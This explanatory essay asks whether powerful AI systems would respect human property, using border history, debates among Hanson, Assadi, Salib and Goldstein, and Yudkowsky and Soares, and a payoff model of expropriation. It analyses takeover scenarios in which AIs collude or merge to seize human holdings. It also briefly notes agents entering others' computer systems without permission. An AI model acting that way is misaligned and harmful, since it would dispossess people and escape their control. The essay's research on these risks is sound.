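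On 23 July 1881, with both armies still advancing, Argentina and Chile signed a treaty that divided Patagonia between them, mostly along the highest peaks of the Andes. Chile, then at war with Peru and Bolivia, gave up its claims to the eastern side. The two governments later came close to war over which peaks the treaty meant, but they went to arbitration and accepted the result. Each had to take the other's army and claims seriously. The Mapuche had held off Spain for more than two centuries, but no government recognised them as a state, so neither Argentina nor Chile regarded taking their land as a breach of the rule.

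## Whether AI systems might keep the human distribution of property

When Argentina and Chile divided Patagonia, each respected the other's claims but not those of the Mapuche. If AI systems ever do most of the world's work and can overpower people, they might respect *human holdings*, the property and other legal entitlements that people have when such systems arrive. Or they might respect only one another's holdings, as Argentina and Chile did.

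No established theory connects *uti possidetis juris* with AI, so the comparison with borders is only an analogy. But some writers on AI and property reason much as Aklilou did at Addis Ababa in 1963, when he warned that every government could lose land once anyone began redrawing borders. The history of borders suggests where that reasoning is likely to hold and where it is likely to fail.

### Why AIs might need secure property

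The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compared living among capable robots to moving abroad. Emigrants who plan to work look for a country where people value their skills, but those who plan to retire care more about whether their savings will be safe. Hanson thought that once robots were vastly more capable than people, people would be like the retired emigrants. They would have little to sell, but they could live comfortably on a small share of a very rich economy if the robots respected their property.

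He said this depended on robots using the same law among themselves as with people. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he advised people and robots to live among each other, so that many alliances would include both. But he gave little reason why robots would keep one law for everyone instead of a separate one for people.

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay from the turn of 2026, Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages, make contracts and own things. People would no longer own the AIs themselves, but they would keep their land, shares and other property. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

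Secure property lets many parties plan and invest without trusting one another personally, so an AI that owns assets, or trades with others that do, depends on it. If a group of AIs took everything people owned, every other AI would learn that a title gives no protection once its owner becomes weak. Any of them might lose its own assets next, or its suppliers might stop working because they expected to lose theirs. Assadi concludes that AIs would do better to leave people's property alone even when taking it would be easy. He calls secure property a focal point and thinks it would hold even if AIs had no affection for people and did not need their labour.

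Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose private and state wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back mostly because nobody's property would look safe afterwards. This is plausible, but Alaskans are also fellow citizens who resemble other Americans in almost every way, and people and AIs will have much less in common.

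His evidence that economies collapse without property comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized grain. Industrial output fell by about 80 per cent, partly because of a civil war. More importantly, the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner in the country, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a government takes everything from one clearly marked group and leaves the rest alone.

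In February 2026, Filan raised a related difficulty in episode 48 of his podcast AXRP. AIs could agree to take property only from owners who no longer produce anything, which would exempt every AI that still had work. Assadi answered that AIs go out of date too. An AI that works today will eventually face competition from better ones and will then live on its savings, as people already do. If it has helped establish that the idle may lose everything, that rule will then apply to it.

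Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined such AIs doing 60 per cent of the work, with weaker ones doing the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on people by striking or demanding higher wages, which could cost the strongest AIs more than they gained from the attack.

In the border game's terms, an AI that owns nothing is a net claimant. Assadi's proposal would give it something to lose, but this works only if the AI's property is large compared with what it could take, so a modest bank account would not deter an AI that could seize a power station.

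### Other rules the AIs could settle on

A focal point lasts only while nobody can easily move to a better one. Assadi considers three alternatives that would leave people with nothing.

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single superintelligent AI owned everything, because an AI that can do everything for itself needs no suppliers and has no equals to alarm. But he thinks this is unlikely. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, AIs that improve their own software set off an explosion of progress, and if it is below one, progress slows. Assadi thinks the recent figure is about as likely to be above one as below it. But he expects it to fall when the supply of chips is fixed and the AIs have to generate all their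 own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

That is a personal estimate from data he calls extremely noisy. He also argues that AIs will join the economy gradually because their skills are uneven, but his examples, such as trouble booking a flight, describe the models of 2025, and such gaps can close quickly. He told Filan that he would put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not.

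Property might instead belong only to AIs that coordinate much better than people can. If they could make perfectly reliable agreements, they would not need property rights to keep the peace. Assadi replies that even fully rational parties can struggle to agree, because they may have reasons to hide what they know and may be unable to bind their future selves. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a flaw in the third AI that a less sophisticated party might not be able to detect.

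Assadi adds that large differences in skill do not usually lead to expropriation. Amazon can organise people and machines in ways a beach ice cream seller never could, yet it leaves his stall alone. He also points out that conquerors often left some property in place, as the British did with several Indian royal houses.

Assadi's harder cases are the Cherokees and the Aboriginal Tasmanians. He argues that the United States acted against its own interests when President Andrew Jackson's government drove the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, because other Native American nations then had less reason to trust its promises. That may be true, but the United States kept the land, and white Americans did not conclude that their own farms were unsafe. Assadi accepts that destroying Tasmanian society was probably rational for the colonists in a narrow sense, because the gap in technology was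 enormous and there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds disputes the last point. He argues that the surviving bands agreed terms with the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, and that the colonists then broke them, which would mean that being able to negotiate did not protect the Tasmanians.

The remaining possibility is that property belongs to AIs simply because they are AIs. Assadi thinks few natural divisions between groups lead to war, and he expects alliances that mix people with AIs. He thinks the surest way to unite AIs against people would be to deny AIs all rights, because they would then share a grievance and have nothing to lose.

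An older essay on the forum LessWrong, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, gives more weight to this danger. It argues that law is stable because it is hard to organise a majority to rob a minority. Conspirators have to approach others who may report them, and anyone who joins has to worry that a later majority may rob them. A sharp line between people and AIs weakens both protections, because each AI can guess which side the others will take without asking them, and the robbery looks like a special case that need not happen again. The essay therefore recommends that the same laws apply to everyone, and welcomes a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures that would blur the line.

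### A separate argument from trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AIs would leave people alone in order to keep trading with them.

In the model, people and AIs start in a prisoner's dilemma. If one side attacks and the other holds back, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if both hold back, each gets 3,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

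However, courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange were worth a thousandth less than the one before, an endless series would add up to only 3,000, and attacking would still yield more. With thousands of exchanges a day, the discount on each would be tiny, so this may not matter much in practice. The result still depends on trade being frequent as well as long-lasting.

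It also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to be better than people at every task, but they point out that this need not end trade. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might do her own tax return in half an hour. She would still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

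The example works because people do not need chips to live. If the AI instead lacked energy, which people do need, it would do better to maintain the servers itself and take the energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein say that AI rights would not keep people safe if human labour lost its value to AIs. Assadi's argument is meant for that situation, in which people live entirely on what they own.

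The two proposals also differ in how far they would separate people from AIs in law. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to full privacy, because AIs could use these rights to gain power quickly. Those limits make sense if people are trying to stay in control, but they would also create the kind of legal boundary that the LessWrong essay warns against.

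### Respecting one another's property and not ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. They answer the argument from property in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt that there will be a society of AIs, because one AI might dominate the rest, or several might merge or build a joint successor to pursue their combined goals.

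Even if many AIs needed a rule of law, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason it should cover people. Two AIs could promise not to touch each other's things without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Other AIs might not see an AI that took from people as a thief, just as people don't see a farmer as a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice. That arrangement seems unlikely to last, though nobody could say exactly how it would end.

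The hen is a poor comparison for the world Assadi describes, because farmers and hens do not trade or settle disputes in court. AIs in his world would have worked for people, traded with them and used the same courts for decades. When Filan raised a similar objection, Assadi said that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. He borrowed an example from the researcher Katja Grace, who suggested that people would happily pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if they could explain the job to them.

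Human law protects some owners who cannot bargain. A baby can inherit a house, and a person with severe dementia can keep one, with a guardian to manage it. This supports Assadi's argument, since everyone has been a baby and may one day have dementia. But guardians and judges usually also care about the people they protect, and AIs might not.

Filan's more troubling example is pigs, which plainly do not want to die but which people kill anyway. If expecting to become the weak ones made the strong treat the weak better, people who expect powerful AI should be especially reluctant to eat animals. Filan thought that people who work on AI risk were vegetarian more often than others, but that most of them still ate meat. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect anyone else's right to life either, and that few people have so far thought about what may come after them, whereas AIs would always know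 that better AIs were coming. That knowledge may well make some difference, but if Filan's impression is right, expecting successors has had only a weak effect on people.

The more serious part of Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds. Assadi's argument assumes that AIs would judge one another by their conduct. If an AI could look inside another and confirm that it was willing to rob people but never AIs, its theft from people would be no reason to trust it less. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs could redesign themselves to make such checks easier. People could not join arrangements based on these checks, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them.

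Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque, even to themselves, and that sharing their internal numbers would not show what they will do later. This is a fair description of present systems, but later AIs might have much better tools or a different design. His reply is better where abilities are unequal, because a weak AI might be no more able than a person to inspect a strong one, and would still have to judge it by how it treated others.

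He is more dismissive of merging. He told Filan that he couldn't see the point of it and didn't think anyone used the nearest existing technique, averaging two models' internal numbers, in a working product. He was mistaken about this, since Google's technical report on Gemma 2 (2024) describes averaging versions of that model. But those were closely related versions from one developer. Combining rivals with different goals would be much harder, because they would first have to agree on how much each goal should count.

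AIs might also develop an ability as far beyond people as language is beyond ants. Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every important means of cooperation. Assadi accepted this, but expected that some AIs would lack the new ability and still be useful, while others would have it but expect a further leap to leave them behind. Both groups would then have a reason to protect those who had already fallen behind.

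### How likely the rule would have to be to break

The earlier game between two governments can show how much these disagreements matter. Suppose the players are now AIs that own property and could take it from one another. As before, each loses 2 a year if everyone starts pressing claims. The AIs can also seize human holdings, which are worth *G* to each of them after subtracting any losses from the seizure itself. With probability *p*, the seizure ends the rule that AIs respect one another's property, and each of them loses 2 a year from the next year onwards. Otherwise the rule continues.

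With *d* again as the discount factor, an AI's expected loss is *p* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*), and it does better by leaving people alone if *G* is less than that. At *d* = 0.9 the expected loss is 18*p*, so the AI will forgo a gain of 1 if *p* is above about 6 per cent, but a gain of 10 only if *p* is above about 56 per cent.

| Gain from taking human holdings (*G*) | *p* needed at *d* = 0.5 | *p* needed at *d* = 0.9 | *p* needed at *d* = 0.99 |
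|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | Never enough | 28% | 2.5% |
| 10 | Never enough | 56% | 5% |
| 20 | Never enough | Never enough | 10% |

A very patient AI would pass up a large gain even if it thought the danger to the rule was small. AIs might be very patient, since they need not age. But an AI that expected its developer to delete it within a year would have little reason to protect a rule that would mostly benefit its successors, unless it shared their goals.

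The same calculation can include trade with people. If that trade is worth *t* a year to an AI and would end if the AI took people's property, the AI holds back when *G* is less than (2*p* + *t*)*d*/(1 − *d*). Assadi's argument has to work when *t* is zero, while Salib and Goldstein's would work even if *p* were zero. The two arguments can also support each other, since at *d* = 0.9 and *G* = 10, trade worth 0.5 a year lowers the necessary *p* from 56 to about 31 per cent.

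Assadi disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the value of *p*, and history is only a rough guide to it. The investors who bought land in Patagonia before its conquest trusted Argentina's government to honour their titles while it took the land from other people, which suggests a low *p* when the victims are clearly outsiders. Zaire's seizures of foreign businesses did much more economic damage, but many of the owners ran their own shops and plantations, so production suffered when they left. If people were only collecting rents and dividends, the AIs could take their property without interrupting any work.

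The game also assumes that a breach either destroys the rule completely or leaves it untouched. African governments mostly kept the rule after a breach and acted against the offender, and AIs might do the same if one of them robbed people. Assadi suggested to Filan that AIs might police one another as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. Such policing could deter an AI acting alone, but if all the strongest AIs shared in the taking, nobody would be left to punish them.

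If there are many AIs, the rule also has to hold against the most reckless of them. Filan wondered what would happen if each had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a seizure of property that others then joined. With 200 AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would start a seizure would be about 63 per cent. Assadi called this possibility "somewhat concerning".

The danger would probably be greatest when AIs no longer needed people and could defeat them, but people still owned most of what was worth taking. Before then, people would own almost everything, so *G* would be very large, but AIs would still need human labour and might lose a fight. Much later, if AIs had earned and invested for decades, they would own most of the world's wealth, and human holdings would be small compared with what the AIs could lose in a general scramble. Rapid progress would increase the danger,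 because AIs could become strong before they had time to become rich.

### Three places people could occupy

The history of inherited borders suggests three positions that people might hold among powerful AIs, each with different consequences for their property.

People might be like Lesotho or Upper Volta, which were weak but still recognised as states. Other African governments supported the borders of such states because many of those governments were weak too. If people had similar standing, AIs would defend human owners against other AIs. An AI that seized a person's farm would have trouble selling it or borrowing against it, because other AIs would refuse to recognise the title. People would keep their property even if they never worked again. Hanson and Assadi hope for this future.

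People might instead be treated like the citizens of a departing empire. Indonesia and Algeria kept the borders that Dutch and French officials had drawn, but took the plantations and farms that Dutch and French citizens owned. AIs would similarly need some way to settle which of them controlled which mine, patent or data centre, and they could use the existing human registers for this while cancelling the shares that people held. Owners whose skills the AIs still needed might keep their property for longer, as the oil companies did in Algeria, and some might receive partial compensation. Unlike the settlers who could leave Algeria for France, however, people would have no other country to go to.

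In the worst case, people would be in the position of the Mapuche. AIs would treat human holdings as land that nobody owned, and would mainly try to avoid fighting one another over it. They might agree on a division before taking anything, and human property deeds would then matter only as descriptions of the property. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly this if there are several AIs.

These positions can look alike. In the first two, for instance, AIs would go on consulting land registers and company records. So even if AIs respect such records, that won't by itself show that people's property is safe.

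AIs would be more likely to keep the human distribution of property if their own titles came from people. An AI that had bought a mine from a pension fund would want other AIs to accept that the fund had owned it. That would give AIs a reason not to treat all human property as ownerless, so people would be less likely to end up in the Mapuche's position. They could still end up in the empire's, because AIs could accept every human title up to a certain date and then expropriate the people who still held one. It would be harder to expropriate only the human shareholders of a company that AIs also partly owned, especially if nobody kept a list of which owners were human.

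The treatment of outdated AIs would be a better test of Assadi's argument. He expects working AIs to protect idle owners because they will one day be idle themselves. If working AIs regularly took outdated AIs' savings, that expectation would have failed, and people could hardly expect better treatment. If outdated AIs kept their savings, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, since AIs might protect each other and still exclude people.

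Whether anyone would act on a human owner's behalf would matter just as much. People with valid deeds but no AI willing to enforce them would be much like Western Sahara when Morocco moved in. Of the three positions, the empire's requires the least from the AIs beyond their own convenience. They would get a ready-made division of the world's assets without having to give people a permanent share.

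### Conventions among today's AI agents

Experiments with language models have begun to show how AI agents settle on shared rules. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random in groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name from the same list without consulting the other. Both gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no indication that it belonged to a larger group.

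The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. They chose some names more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. A small group of agents that always used a different name could sometimes get the rest to adopt it, although the number needed varied considerably between models.

This shows that AI agents can form a convention without a leader, and that a determined minority can overturn one. But the agents had no reason to care which name they settled on, so their problem was like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Property is different because some owners have much more than others, and a strong agent may gain by breaking the rule.

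*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai et al., 2024) came closer to this by simulating a world in which agents could farm, trade or rob one another. The agents fought at first, then submitted to a single ruler and mostly lived in peace. That peace depended on the ruler's power to enforce it, so the result supports Hobbes more than Assadi's argument, which requires AIs of different strengths to respect property without a common master. The researchers had also given the agents human-like drives, and the models may have been following a familiar story from the human writing they were trained on.

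A more direct test would give agents unequal property and include one group that could own things but not defend them. Researchers could then let some of the stronger agents rob that group and measure whether the others became more likely to rob one another. This would estimate *p* for those models, though not for the far more capable AIs the argument is about. The researchers could also make the weak group easier or harder to recognise, to test whether a sharp line between groups makes robbery easier to contain.

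In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests or training. The agents owned nothing and had no lasting dealings with those organisations, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what AIs would do in a settled order where they had property to lose.
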